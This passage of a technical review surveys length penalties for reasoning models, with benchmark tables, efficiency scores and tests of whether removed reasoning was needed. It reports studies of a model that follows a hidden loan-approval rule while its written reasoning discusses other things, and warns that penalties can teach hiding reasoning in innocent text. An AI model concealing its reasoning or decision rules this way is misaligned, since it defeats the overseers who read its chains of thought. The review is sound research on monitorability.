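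The post's main example is a model that approves or rejects loan applications. It was rewarded for following a hidden rule, such as approving only Canadians, and learned to follow the rule while writing about other things. The trained model followed the rule 99.5% of the time with its reasoning. When the researcher Andy Arditi forced it to answer immediately, it followed the rule 81.3% of the time if the prompt asked only for a recommendation, and 73.6% if the prompt still asked for reasoning. The post attributes the gap to the unfamiliar format. But the reasoning may also have helped the model follow the rule, since guessing would be right about half the time if both outcomes were equally common.

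If reasoning text is useless, even a tiny penalty per token should remove it. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* develops this idea mathematically, treating reasoning as a search for the shortest route to a goal. In the ideal case, a small enough penalty only breaks ties between equally accurate policies, so the best policy is the one with the shortest reasoning among the most accurate. The LessWrong post also suggests that a length penalty might leave only useful reasoning, but advises against using one because it could teach the model to hide reasoning in innocent-looking text.

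Comparing a model's responses to the same question gives more direct evidence of redundancy. Arora and Zanette sampled eight responses per question from their 7-billion-parameter model. The shortest correct response was on average 44% below the mean length on grade-school problems, 32% below on MATH500 and 26% below on AIME. Some of the short responses may have been lucky, but the model could often reach the right answer with much less text. Asking it to be brief had little effect. On MATH500, it averaged 3,435 tokens when told to use fewer than 256, and 3,815 when told to use fewer than 4,096.

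### What a simple penalty removed

Arora and Zanette trained this model for 100 steps on 3,200 mathematics problems, using the relative penalty at several strengths. The table gives average tokens and accuracy.

| Model | Grade-school problems | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,547, 92.0% | 4,086, 93.2% | 12,837, 56.3% |
| Trained without a penalty (α = 0) | 1,271, 92.6% | 3,416, 92.7% | 11,800, 54.1% |
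| α = 0.1 | 528, 90.3% | 2,568, 91.0% | 10,802, 53.0% |
| α = 0.4 | 133, 83.6% | 1,678, 84.4% | 8,798, 49.9% |

At α = 0.1, the model used two-thirds fewer tokens on grade-school problems but only 16% fewer on AIME. This is the expected pattern if the penalty mainly removed redundancy, because the original model's response lengths varied most on the easy problems.

Only part of this saving came from the penalty, because training without it also shortened the responses. That shortening accounts for 27% of the saving at α = 0.1 on grade-school problems, 44% on MATH500 and 51% on AIME. Arora and Zanette traced it to the training software, which divided each response's contribution by its length and so favored short correct answers. With the division removed, training without a penalty barely changed the average length across the three tests.

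Arora and Zanette also counted words associated with backtracking, such as "wait" and "actually." On MATH500, the average fell from 19.14 per response in the original model to 6.39 at α = 0.4, but accuracy also fell by almost nine points, so some of the lost backtracking may have been useful. The result at α = 0.05 is better evidence of redundancy. Backtracking words fell to 8.89 per response, less than half the original number, while accuracy fell by only two points. These words also became rarer relative to the length of the text, so the model did more than shorten everything evenly. However, a keyword count can miss checks phrased in other words, and Arora and Zanette give no count for the model trained without a penalty.

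One example of redundancy comes from a question that asks how many more euros than pounds a traveler gets after changing half of $300 into each currency. At α = 0.2, the model did the whole calculation in its thinking section and repeated it in the answer section. At α = 0.4, it listed the steps without numbers in the thinking section and calculated only in the answer section. Measuring only the thinking section would exaggerate the saving, but the model did stop doing the calculation twice.

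The benefit is less clear on hard problems. Cutting the original model off at 16,000 tokens gave 54.3% on AIME with an average of 10,467 tokens, about as good as the model trained at α = 0.1. Much of the saving on AIME could come from stopping earlier on long attempts that were going to fail. The trained model was clearly better on MATH500, where it scored 91.0% with 2,568 tokens, compared with 88.9% and 3,316 tokens for the original model cut off at 8,000.

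How much reasoning a model can drop without losing accuracy also depends on how it is trained. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* reports that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on grade-school problems still solved them using 90% less reasoning. Arora and Zanette's strongest penalty produced a similar cut on such problems, but accuracy fell by more than eight points.

### Lost accuracy as a training problem

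In *DLER*, Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA argue that when length penalties reduce accuracy, the cause is often poor optimization rather than the simplicity of the penalty. They kept the simplest penalty, truncation at 4,000 tokens, and changed other parts of the training.

One change was to scale advantages across the whole batch of questions. GRPO ordinarily divides by each group's standard deviation, which can distort the advantages when truncation makes rewards noisier. Under ordinary GRPO, accuracy on AIME kept falling as responses got shorter. With batch-wide scaling, accuracy began to recover after about 100 steps and ended around three points higher at a similar length.

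Another change raised the upper limit on how much an update can increase a token's probability. The tokens that hit this limit were often words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively," which can start a new line of reasoning. When updates excluded these tokens, the model settled too early on a narrow set of responses. The team also discarded questions on which all rollouts received the same reward.

With all three changes, the 7-billion-parameter model's average response over five mathematics tests fell from 7,747 tokens to 2,405, a cut of 69%. Accuracy rose on every test, by between 0.2 points on AIME 2024 and 4.1 points on Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions. Other penalties tested with the same training recipe traded length against accuracy rather than improving both.

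The team's analysis of the AIME responses suggests that the model dropped whole steps. The average number of steps fell from 461 to 118, while the average step shrank only from 34 tokens to 29. Shorter wording alone would have left the number of steps about the same. But the team counted a new step at each blank line, so a model that put several shortened steps into one paragraph could produce similar figures. Much of the drop also came from wrong responses, which fell from an average of 736 steps to 131, while correct ones fell from 245 to 108.

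Responses took less time as well as fewer tokens. On one GPU, the average time for a single AIME response fell from 93 seconds to 24. Since the network is the same size, this is good evidence that each response used less computation.

The comparison of parallel attempts is less convincing evidence of efficiency. The trained model made 256 attempts per question in 85 seconds and solved 83.3% of the problems at least once. The original model needed 16 attempts and 221 seconds to do the same. The trained model was faster, but based on average attempt lengths, it generated about 830,000 tokens per question, roughly four times the original model's 210,000.

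Even with better optimization, a stronger model lost some accuracy. When Liu and colleagues trained NVIDIA's 8-billion-parameter Nemotron-Nano, its responses became 54% shorter, but its AIME accuracy fell from 66.4% to 63.5%. They attribute the drop to the public training problems, which may have been too easy for the model. They restored the accuracy by taking the largest quarter of the parameter changes, scaling them by 0.7 and adding them to the original model. The merged model scored 66.7%, and its responses were still 46% shorter than the original's.

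### Penalizing only mastered questions

Li and Duo's team at Xiaomi and Peking University try to avoid penalizing reasoning that the model needs. As described earlier, their reward penalizes length only when every rollout for a question is correct, and only in responses longer than the median:

penalty = (length − median) / (maximum − median)

The condition is a practical test of redundancy because the model has just solved the question several times in fewer tokens. The test is imperfect because the team samples only eight rollouts, and a model that solves a question 90% of the time will get all eight right 43% of the time. In those cases, the penalty will sometimes discourage reasoning that prevents an occasional error.

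In the main experiment, the team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 113,000 mathematics problems, with mastered questions making up 10% of each batch. Responses shortened faster than under penalties that used one fixed threshold for all questions. A version that cut off responses to mastered questions instead of penalizing them led to unstable training and repetitive text. Because truncation worked in *DLER*, this failure may have come more from the training setup than from truncation itself.

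The team then tested the model on subjects that its compression training had not covered, using a checkpoint that had lost about three points on AIME.

| Test | Subject | Change in length | Change in score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | −31.7% | −1.7 |
| MATH500 | Mathematics | −41.6% | −0.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | −34.8% | −0.4 |
| MMLU-Redux | General knowledge | −33.4% | +1.1 |
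| IFEval | Following instructions | −22.8% | +0.9 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Programming | −31.8% | +3.7 |
| ZebraLogic | Logic puzzles | −22.1% | −1.3 |

Part of the programming gain came from programs that no longer ran past the length limit. The team reports that about 18% of the programs that had previously exceeded the limit now fit within it and got full credit. For this to explain the whole gain of 3.7 points, the limit would have had to cut off about a fifth of all programs before compression. Finishing more answers is useful under a length limit, but it doesn't mean that the reasoning improved.

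Li and Duo conclude that compression is a learned policy about what to compute, rather than "cosmetic brevity". Its transfer to new subjects partly supports this, because a trick that works only in mathematics, such as replacing sentences with equations, would not shorten answers about general knowledge. Moving text into the answer section would not reduce the measured length either, because the team counts the full response. But a clipped style shortens answers on almost any subject, and their 30-billion-parameter model adopted one during compression. The cuts of 22% to 42% are small enough that wording could explain much of them.

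Differences in how much the model shortened its answers to different questions are harder to explain by wording. It shortened them more on MATH500 than on the harder AIME. The 30-billion-parameter model's longest responses, often to problems it could not solve, stayed near the limit, while its shortest stayed short even after its ordinary style returned. This suggests that the model had learned something about which questions need little reasoning.

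The evidence that such learning lasts is weaker. In another run on the 7-billion-parameter model, 20 compression steps cut the average length by 16%. After about 90 further steps that rewarded only accuracy, responses were back to 97% of their original length and accuracy was about one point higher than at the start. The restored text may have improved accuracy, but it may also have returned because the penalty had ended, as we would expect from the vestigial reasoning argument.

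### A coding agent that needed fewer rounds

The team's most persuasive evidence comes from MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion parameters that uses 15 billion of them for each token. It is far larger than the models in most controlled studies of length penalties. As an agent, it repeatedly writes a command, has a tool run it, and reads the result before deciding what to do next. The team tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects.

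After 100 steps of training on coding tasks with the same conditional penalty, the agent's average length per problem fell from 105,000 tokens to 34,200, and the number of rounds fell from 96 to 46. Its score fell from 72.1 to 70.3, a difference of about nine problems.

Although the penalty counted tokens, not rounds, about three-quarters of the saving came from using fewer rounds. At the original average of roughly 1,090 tokens per round, 46 rounds would have taken about 50,000 tokens. The rest of the saving came from shortening the average round to about 740 tokens.

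Rewording a command doesn't reduce the number of commands, so a change of format cannot easily produce this result. Each round the agent skips also saves the work of running a tool and reading its output. However, the agent could use fewer rounds without reasoning any better, either by combining several commands in one round or by submitting its changes without testing them. The benchmark would reveal skipped tests only if they would have caught an error that affects the final grade.

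After 80 steps of compression training on ordinary mathematics, programming and logic problems without tools, the model also used fewer rounds on agent tasks. With its thinking mode off, it used 96 rounds instead of 110, and its score fell from 73.4 to 72.3. It had received no compression training on agent tasks, so it could not have learned a trick specific to them. Conversely, the agent given compression training on coding tasks used 44% fewer tokens on GPQA Diamond, where its score rose from 83.3 to 84.5, and 25% fewer on AIME 2025, where its score fell from 86.5 to 85.3.

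These results make it unlikely that the shortening is purely cosmetic. But a general habit of doing less would also transfer, and whether that habit is efficient depends on what the model stops doing.

### Muse Spark's three phases

Meta's April 2026 announcement of Muse Spark describes how a penalty on thinking time affected this large commercial model during training. On some tests, including AIME, the model first improved by thinking longer. It then began solving problems with far fewer tokens, which Meta calls "thought compression." Later, its responses grew longer again and its results improved further.

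We would expect this renewed growth if compression had removed redundant text. Suppose 2,000 extra tokens only repeat earlier steps. They lower the average reward, so training removes them. Later, the model uses the same number of extra tokens to try a new approach, which raises accuracy from 70% to 85%. Under the linear penalty at γ = 0.00005, the average reward would rise from 0.63 at 2,000 tokens to 0.68 at 4,000, so training would favor the longer response.

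Other explanations are possible. Response lengths in *DLER* also fell and then rose during training, partly because harder questions entered the training batches as the model learned to solve them within the limit. Meta may have changed its mix of questions or the strength of its penalty, and a switch to clipped wording could also explain the middle phase.

Meta's text does not give the penalty's formula or strength, explain how Meta measured thinking time, or report token counts and accuracy for each phase. It also omits results from the tests outside the subset. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Meta did not disclose the model's size, architecture, or training data and methods. The account shows that a leading developer considered the penalty useful, but outsiders cannot check what reasoning the model removed.

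### What these results cannot exclude

Comparing a trained model only with its starting point can hide accuracy lost to a length penalty. Further training often raises accuracy by itself, so a penalized model can improve on its starting point and still be less accurate than it would have been without the penalty. Arora and Zanette trained a 3-billion-parameter base model to combine given numbers into a target number, and it reached 67.5% without a penalty and 59.7% with one. Compared only with the base model, the penalized version would have looked like a success. *DLER*'s gains and the results for the Xiaomi agent rest mainly on comparisons with the starting model.

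The tests also grade only final results, so they can miss other losses. For instance, Arora and Zanette's compressed models were generally less likely to mention a hint that had changed their answer.

Stable accuracy also does not show that the problem never needed the missing steps. The model may have learned to do them inside the network, as the loan model apparently did with its hidden rule. This still saves computation in an ordinary model, but developers who relied on reading the reasoning can no longer see those steps, and this loss appears in the token count as a saving.

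## Efficiency scores and how they can mislead

Researchers often combine accuracy and length into a single score to rank models. Every such score determines how much accuracy a model can lose for a given reduction in length without lowering its score. If the score favors brevity too heavily, a model that guesses in a few words can outrank one that solves the problems. The ranking also depends on how the researchers measure length.

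### What to count

In *OckBench*, Du, Kang and colleagues (2025) ran two models from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family on the same 200 questions. The smaller has 9 billion parameters. The larger has 397 billion but uses only 17 billion for each token. The operation counts in the table are estimates that assume two operations per active parameter for each token.

| Measure | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
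| Accuracy | 21.5% | 67.5% |
| Tokens per response | 116,222 | 26,178 |
| Operations per response | about 2,090 trillion | about 890 trillion |
| Price of all 200 responses | $3.5 | $12.3 |

The smaller model used 4.4 times as many tokens and 2.4 times as many operations as the larger one, yet it cost less than a third as much. It was also slightly cheaper per correct answer, at about 8 cents compared with 9, although Du and colleagues warn that wordy small models can be more expensive to run. Prices also depend on competition and profit margins, so they are a poor guide to how much computation a model uses.

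A model or its developer can lower most of these measures without saving any computation.

| What the score counts | What can lower it without saving computation |
|---|---|
| Thinking tokens | Moving reasoning to the answer section |
| All output tokens | Making more internal passes per token |
| Characters | Abbreviating words in ways that take more tokens |
| Waiting time | Running several attempts in parallel |
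| Price | Charging less per token |

A full count of operations avoids these problems, but outsiders can't calculate one for a closed model whose size is secret. For most comparisons, the total number of output tokens is the best available measure.

Each model family has its own tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. When Du and colleagues applied several tokenizers to the same text, the token counts differed by at most 10%. *Beyond Accuracy* reports that ranking models by character count instead of token count barely changes the order.

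The choice between counting tokens and counting characters can matter more when the text is full of numbers. *LLMTHINKBENCH* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested models on simple tasks such as adding and sorting. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning wrote 68% more tokens per answer than Qwen3-14B, but 126% more characters. The tokenizers may explain part of that difference, and the kind of text each model wrote may explain the rest. A small gap in tokens between two model families is therefore weak evidence that one is more efficient, but a fivefold gap is too large to be a tokenizer effect.

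### Accuracy divided by the square root of length

Gan and colleagues compare models with this score:

score = accuracy in percent / √(average tokens)

The efficiency score is 0.33 for the original model (37.0% accuracy with 12,736 tokens) and 0.53 for TNT (41.0% with 5,893 tokens). TNT was more accurate and used fewer tokens, so any sensible score would rank it higher. The choice of formula affects the ranking only when one model is more accurate and the other uses fewer tokens.

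The score can fail badly in those cases. A hypothetical model that guesses in 100 tokens and is right 10% of the time would score 10 / √100 = 1.0, almost twice TNT's score. Cutting length to a quarter doubles the score at the same accuracy, so a model can lose half its accuracy in the process and keep the same score. The original model could fall to 18.5% accuracy with 3,184 tokens and still score 0.33.

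The published results include milder cases. One version of AdaptThink had an accuracy of 36.1%, slightly below the original model's, but its efficiency score was 0.50 because it used only 5,104 tokens. The final AutoThink model was more accurate, at 40.0%, but got the same score.

### The Overthinking Score

Srivastava and colleagues use a harmonic mean, a type of average that is low whenever either of its two parts is low. Despite its name, a higher Overthinking Score is better:

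score = 2 × accuracy × efficiency / (accuracy + efficiency)

efficiency = 1 − (average tokens − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

Accuracy runs from 0 to 1. "Shortest" and "longest" are the lowest and highest average lengths among the models in the comparison, so the model with the lowest average length has an efficiency of 1 and the model with the highest has an efficiency of 0.

This formula limits how much a guesser can gain. In a comparison with TNT and the original model, the guesser has an efficiency of 1 but an accuracy of only 0.10, so it scores 0.18, while TNT scores 0.47. But the original model scores below the guesser even though it is right almost four times as often. Its outputs are the longest of the three, so its efficiency and score are both 0.

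A model's score also depends on which models it is compared with. If the researchers added a fourth model that averaged 25,000 tokens, the original model's score would rise from 0 to 0.42, although the model itself had not changed. A developer could therefore improve a model's score by comparing it with wordier competitors.

In the published results, which average the efficiency score over the tasks, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini scored 0.413, with 35.8% accuracy and 89 tokens per answer. Phi-4-reasoning-plus scored 0.288, with 69.5% accuracy and 6,781 tokens per answer. Its longer answers were wasteful for such simple tasks, since the ordinary Phi-4 reached 78.9% accuracy with 379 tokens. But a user who needed right answers would still be better off with Phi-4-reasoning-plus than with Phi-3-mini.

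*THOUGHTTERMINATOR* (2025) uses a similar name for a different measure, in which lower is better. It takes the shortest correct answer that any model gave to each question and averages how many tokens a model's responses run over that length. The average includes wrong responses, so a short wrong guess can score better than any correct answer. If the shortest correct answer took 500 tokens, it scores 0, while a wrong guess of 100 tokens scores −400.

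### OckBench

Du and colleagues built OckBench to expose differences in output length between models of similar accuracy. They started with a large pool of questions and kept those that a varied set of models answered correctly between 10% and 90% of the time. From these they chose the 100 mathematics, 60 programming and 40 science questions on which output length varied most between models. They measure length by counting the whole output.

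The 2026 version compares 37 models and settings. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, at its maximum setting, answered 82.5% of the questions correctly and used 83,585 tokens per response. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, at medium effort, answered 82.0% correctly and used 3,177 tokens, about a twenty-sixth as many. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 used roughly a quarter as many tokens as Opus 4.6, and its accuracy was 1.5 points lower. These gaps are probably larger than users would see on ordinary questions, because the team picked questions on which response lengths differ.

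OckBench's score subtracts a penalty from accuracy instead of dividing by length:

score = accuracy in percent − 10 × ln(average tokens / 10,000 + 1)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which grows more slowly as length increases. Doubling the length lowers the score by at most 6.9 points. The hypothetical guesser scores 9.9, the original model 28.8 and TNT 36.4, which is a sensible order.

The table shows four scores calculated from OckBench's results for GPT-5.5 at five effort settings. The simplest score is the number of correct answers per 1,000 tokens. The Overthinking Score uses the settings with the shortest and longest outputs.

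| Effort | Accuracy | Tokens | Correct per 1,000 tokens | Accuracy / √length | Overthinking Score | OckBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 260 | 1.00 | 1.61 | 0.41 | 25.7 |
| Low | 75.0% | 1,603 | 0.47 | 1.87 | 0.82 | 73.5 |
| Medium | 86.0% | 4,692 | 0.18 | 1.26 | 0.75 | 82.2 |
| High | 88.5% | 10,018 | 0.09 | 0.88 | 0.39 | 81.6 |
| Extra high | 90.0% | 13,271 | 0.07 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 81.6 |

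The simple ratio ranks no reasoning effort highest, although the model then gets about three-quarters of the questions wrong. Two scores rank low effort highest, and OckBench's ranks medium highest. The Overthinking Score ranks no effort above high effort.

OckBench's order is the most plausible of the four, but it depends on the factor of 10. With a factor of 5, extra-high effort would rank above medium. Du and colleagues chose 10 partly because it put models they expected to be better near the top. They don't claim 10 suits other benchmarks or reflects what a correct answer is worth to a user. Four more correct answers in 100 might easily justify 8,600 extra tokens per question in medicine, but not in casual conversation.

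### Splitting efficiency into its causes

*Beyond Accuracy* starts from correct answers per 1,000 tokens and splits this ratio into parts:

correct answers per 1,000 tokens = 1,000 × completion rate × correctness when complete / average tokens

The completion rate is the share of responses that end before the token limit. Correctness when complete is the share of those responses that are right. Multiplying the two gives accuracy, because an unfinished response counts as wrong.

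The table gives results for four models on CogniLoad, which tests whether a model can track changes in people's clothes, tastes and other attributes through a long list of statements. The prompt and response together could have at most 32,768 tokens.

| Model | Completion rate | Correctness when complete | Accuracy | Average tokens | Correct per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98% | 78% | 76% | 6,232 | 0.123 |
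| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77% | 97% | 75% | 14,416 | 0.052 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99% | 38% | 38% | 3,339 | 0.114 |
| GPT-5 mini | 97% | 82% | 79% | 8,878 | 0.089 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini are about equally accurate but fail for different reasons. Gemini 2.5 Pro is nearly always right when it finishes, so it needs shorter reasoning or a higher limit. o4-mini finishes almost every time but makes more mistakes. The ratio is misleading on its own because it ranks Flash-Lite above GPT-5 mini, even though Flash-Lite is less than half as accurate. For many of the 25 models, wrong answers in finished responses reduced the ratio more than length did.

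The average length can be split further if researchers can estimate how much work each question requires. For grade-school problems, they might count the steps in a reference solution. The formula is:

average tokens = average work × average overhead × coupling

Overhead is the number of tokens per unit of work. Coupling shows whether overhead rises or falls as questions get larger. Suppose a model writes 500 tokens on a question with 10 units of work and 2,000 tokens on one with 100 units. Its overhead is 50 on the small question and 20 on the large one, or 35 on average. The average work is 55 units, so if overhead were 35 on both questions, the average response would be 1,925 tokens. The actual average is 1,250, so the coupling is 1,250 divided by 1,925, or about 0.65.

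On CogniLoad, average overhead ranged from 13.7 to 127 tokens per unit of work. The model with the lowest overhead, Xiaomi's MiMo-7B-RL, was right only 6% of the time. Coupling was 0.60 or lower for every model, so all of them wrote less per unit of work on larger problems. They may have reasoned more efficiently or skipped necessary steps, and we can't tell which from coupling alone.

Efficiency seems to be a fairly stable property of a model. Across pairs of benchmarks, rankings by correct answers per 1,000 tokens had a median correlation of 0.64, compared with 0.34 for rankings by accuracy. Both figures are uncertain because the comparison included only 14 models.

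### Grading the reasoning itself

Token counts and final answers don't show whether the reasoning made progress. *ReEfBench* (Fu, Gu et al., 2026) measures this with logic problems whose solutions are known exactly. In each problem, the model must decide whether a conclusion follows from statements such as "all A are B". A statement's depth is the smallest number of layers of inference between it and the given facts. The benchmark has 100 problems at each depth from 3 to 11, with irrelevant facts added as distractions.

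A language model splits each response into sentences and extracts the logical statements. Ordinary software then checks whether each statement follows from the given facts and calculates its depth. The extraction agreed well with human labels on a sample of 1,000. The team combines the results into six scores. The efficiency score depends on the depth gained per token and on how late in the response new valid conclusions still appear.

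The table gives results for the hardest problems, at depth 11.

| Model | Average depth reached | Tokens | Efficiency score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 10.5 | 16,800 | 0.47 | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, thinking on | 10.3 | 3,500 | 0.60 | 63% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 10.0 | 3,400 | 0.59 | 30% |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking off | 4.7 | 700 | 0.67 | 2% |

Claude Opus 4.5 reached nearly the same depth as Qwen3-235B-Thinking with about a fifth of the tokens and gave more correct answers. This is better evidence of efficiency than a short response alone, because the software checked the steps. But the small Qwen3-4B has the highest efficiency score in the table, although it almost never solved these problems. Fu and colleagues call such models "lazy guessers" and describe their high scores as an artifact of brevity.

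Comparing models by the depth they reach can also obscure differences in accuracy. The team concludes that deep reasoning doesn't require long responses, partly because the Instruct model reaches almost the same depth as the Thinking model. But at depth 11, the Instruct model's accuracy is 21 points lower.

The grading rules also have gaps. A reflection counts as effective only if a new or deeper valid conclusion follows within about five sentences, so a check that correctly confirms an earlier step does not count. A valid statement gets its full depth even if the response leaves out the steps leading to it, so a model that asserted the right conclusion without deriving it would get the same depth score as one that worked through every step.

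### Hidden reasoning, cut-off answers and averages

Many companies show users only a summary of the model's reasoning. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* compared the visible text with the number of tokens billed. Open models had 3 to 3.4 visible characters per billed token, about the normal ratio for a tokenizer. Google's Gemini models had about 1, and OpenAI's models and newer Claude models had about 0.3. Counting only the visible text would therefore understate the output of the last group roughly tenfold.

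Some providers also report reasoning tokens separately, but Nous Research often found these figures unreliable. Some figures covered only the summary of the reasoning, and others exceeded the total for the whole response. The team relied mainly on total billed tokens, which can't show how much reasoning a closed model did in each section.

Cut-off answers distort averages because the software records the limit instead of the length the model needed. Suppose a model needs 6,000 tokens for half of its questions and 20,000 for the other half, and the limit is 8,000. The recorded average is 7,000 tokens, although the model needs 13,000 on average. If training shortened the long answers to 10,000 tokens, the recorded average would not change. Nous Research avoided the problem by choosing questions that models could finish within 30,000 tokens, but this excludes the hardest ones.

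A model's average token count over easy and hard questions mostly reflects the hard ones, because their responses are much longer. If a model goes from 200 to 800 tokens on an easy question and from 20,000 to 19,000 on a hard one, its average falls by 200 tokens, even though it now writes four times as much on the easy question. Nous Research corrects for this by dividing each token count by that of efficient reference models on the same question, then averaging the ratios. On trivial questions, such as naming the capital of Australia, most open models used about four times as many tokens as the reference models. Mistral's Magistral models used up to ten times as many on these questions, but only about three times as many on mathematics problems.

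Benchmarks of hard problems can miss this kind of waste. OckBench, for example, leaves out questions that nearly every model gets right. To address this, *THOUGHTTERMINATOR* adds DUMB500, a set of deliberately easy questions.

### What to report instead of one number

Reporting accuracy at several fixed token budgets lets readers decide for themselves how to weigh accuracy against length. An evaluator might allow 1,000, 4,000, 16,000 and 64,000 tokens and count unfinished responses as wrong. A guesser would stay near 10% at every budget, so its low accuracy would be visible however short its responses were. The results also show how much a model's accuracy depends on length. When Srivastava and colleagues limited Phi-4-reasoning to 1,024 tokens, its accuracy fell from 72.2% to 53.5%. Evaluators should state whether they told the model about the limit, since a model told its budget may adjust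 its reasoning to fit.

**Full token counts by section** show whether a model has saved tokens overall or just moved its reasoning elsewhere. The counts should cover the thinking section, the answer section, tool calls, any parallel attempts and the whole system. Evaluators should also report the share of responses that were cut off and, if they know it, the number of internal passes per token. For a closed model, outsiders may only have the billed total.

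In the ReEfBench results, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 78% accuracy with 671 tokens when thinking was off, and 94% with 1,398 tokens when it was on. Dividing accuracy by the square root of length gives a higher score with thinking off (3.0) than with it on (2.5). Results by difficulty, measured here by depth, are more useful because they show where the model needs its reasoning.

| Depth of problem | Accuracy, thinking off | Accuracy, thinking on |
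|---|---|---|
| 3 to 6 | 100% | 100% |
| 7 | 95% | 97% |
| 8 | 74% | 99% |
| 9 | 56% | 98% |
| 10 | 49% | 87% |
| 11 | 32% | 63% |

Thinking doesn't improve accuracy up to depth 6, and it helps only a little at depth 7. From depth 8 onward, turning it off lowers accuracy by 25 to 42 points. A developer with these figures could save tokens by using thinking only on the harder problems.

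## Tests of whether the removed reasoning was needed

When a length penalty shortens a model's responses and accuracy stays the same, evaluators can test whether the removed reasoning was needed. They can cut the reasoning off, delete parts of it, or give the model tasks where shortcuts cause errors.

### Stopping early and forcing an answer

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, cut off a finished chain of thought after each sentence. At each cut, they add an end-of-thinking marker and the opening words of an answer, then record the model's answer. Suppose the model writes six sentences of reasoning for a multiple-choice question, and its answers after zero to six sentences are C, C, B, C, D, D, D. The answer last changes after the fourth sentence, so the fifth and sixth did not affect it.

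The single B is a brief flip. Datta and colleagues found about three such flips per response on multiple-choice and numeric questions. Because flips can make a settled answer look unsettled, the team also ran the analysis counting only changes that lasted several sentences.

On average, Qwen3-4B changed its answer on only 32% of questions and wrote another 760 tokens after the last change. In *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026) tested five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They found that 41% to 52% of reasoning tokens came after the forced answer first matched the final one. Their measure finds more redundancy because it counts from the first match, which may be a lucky guess that the model later abandons and then returns to.

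How much of the reasoning is redundant depends heavily on the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (120 billion). When the models were forced to answer early on general-knowledge questions, their answers usually matched the final answer from the start. On graduate-level science questions, the forced answers started near chance and improved as the reasoning continued. The team also trained classifiers to predict the final answer from the model's internal activity. Stopping when a classifier was confident saved up to 80% of tokens on the general-knowledge questions and 30% on the science ones, with similar accuracy.

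An unchanged answer suggests that the later reasoning was redundant, but that reasoning may have had another effect, such as changing the model's confidence. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a forecasting model's forced answer matched its usual one on 67% of questions. Reasoning made the model more confident in its leading answer on two-thirds of questions, which matters to a user who wants a probability.

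A settled answer is also much easier to recognize once the whole response is available. Min and colleagues checked what would have happened if the models had stopped as soon as they were confident, or as soon as they gave the same answer three times in a row. The answer at that point was wrong in 44% of cases under the first rule and 64% under the second. The models would have corrected about half of those wrong answers had they continued.

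Cutting reasoning short can also lower accuracy in itself. When Su and colleagues halved the normal token budget on AIME problems, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 17% with an ordinary chain of thought, but 53% when told not to reason in writing. At 30% of the normal budget, it solved 7% and 47%. Grok 4.1 was far more robust, solving 83% with a tenth of its normal chain of thought.

DeepSeek solved 53% of the problems with no written reasoning but only 17% when its reasoning was cut off halfway, so much of the loss came from the interruption. The 17% alone therefore doesn't show that the second half of the reasoning was responsible for most of the correct answers. Su and colleagues suggest that a half-finished chain of reasoning leaves the model in an inconsistent state. A simpler possibility is that many responses ran out of tokens before giving an answer, which remains open because the paper does not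 explain how the team obtained answers from responses that hit the limit.

If accuracy drops after some of the reasoning is cut, that is weak evidence that the missing text was needed, while an unchanged answer is better evidence that it wasn't. Evaluators should compare each shortened run with one that has no reasoning, and explicitly ask the model to give its final answer. They should also cap the length of that answer, because models told that thinking is over often keep reasoning in the answer section.

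### Deleting and merging steps

Deleting single steps can show whether a particular check or restatement contributed anything. Lee and Yu (2026), in *Valid ≠ Necessary*, tried this on short chains of thought written by Llama-3.1-8B, a chat model from Meta. They used small language models to score each step on four measures:

- its similarity to the previous step
- its similarity to the question
- how much information it carried for its length
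- how much it changed the meaning of the text so far

Lee and Yu deleted steps that repeated the previous one or strayed from the question. They used a language model to merge wordy steps, and steps that added little, into shorter ones. They then removed the stated answer and had the model work it out again from the remaining text.

| Test | Change in tokens | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
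| Grade-school mathematics | −31% | 82.0%, 81.1% |
| Commonsense questions | −53% | 70.3%, 69.9% |
| Science questions | −44% | 83.7%, 84.6% |

The model might have kept its accuracy by redoing the missing work. To test this, Lee and Yu randomly deleted half the steps in the grade-school solutions. This saved about as many tokens (33%), but accuracy fell to 66.7%, so it mattered which steps they removed. Models trained to grade reasoning were little help in choosing them. Replacing the four measures with one of these models saved only 6% of tokens, because it detects errors and a redundant step can be correct.

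When Lee and Yu deleted only near-repetitions, accuracy rose to 84.5%, though part of that gain could come from giving the model a second chance to answer. When they also deleted every step that barely changed the meaning, accuracy fell to 76.7%. Merging those steps under safeguards instead of deleting them brought accuracy back up to 81.1%. So a step that seems to add little can still connect two others.

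If deleting a step doesn't lower accuracy, the step was probably redundant in that response. If deleting it lowers accuracy but merging it with other steps doesn't, the model needed the content but could have expressed it in fewer words.

This test can underestimate how much reasoning a model needs, because a model may need a step to write the next one but not to give the answer once the next one is written. In the tank example, the model first works out that 10 liters leaked to find that 30 are left. Once it has written the 30, it can finish without the 10. Lee and Yu acknowledge that they checked only final answers, not how the reasoning would have continued. A stricter version would delete a step and have the model rewrite everything after it several times.

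Deleting steps one at a time can also mislead. If a response contains the same check twice, removing either copy changes nothing, but removing both may leave an error uncaught. The grade-school solutions averaged only 215 tokens, so the results may not carry over to reasoning models that write thousands of tokens.

### Measuring progress

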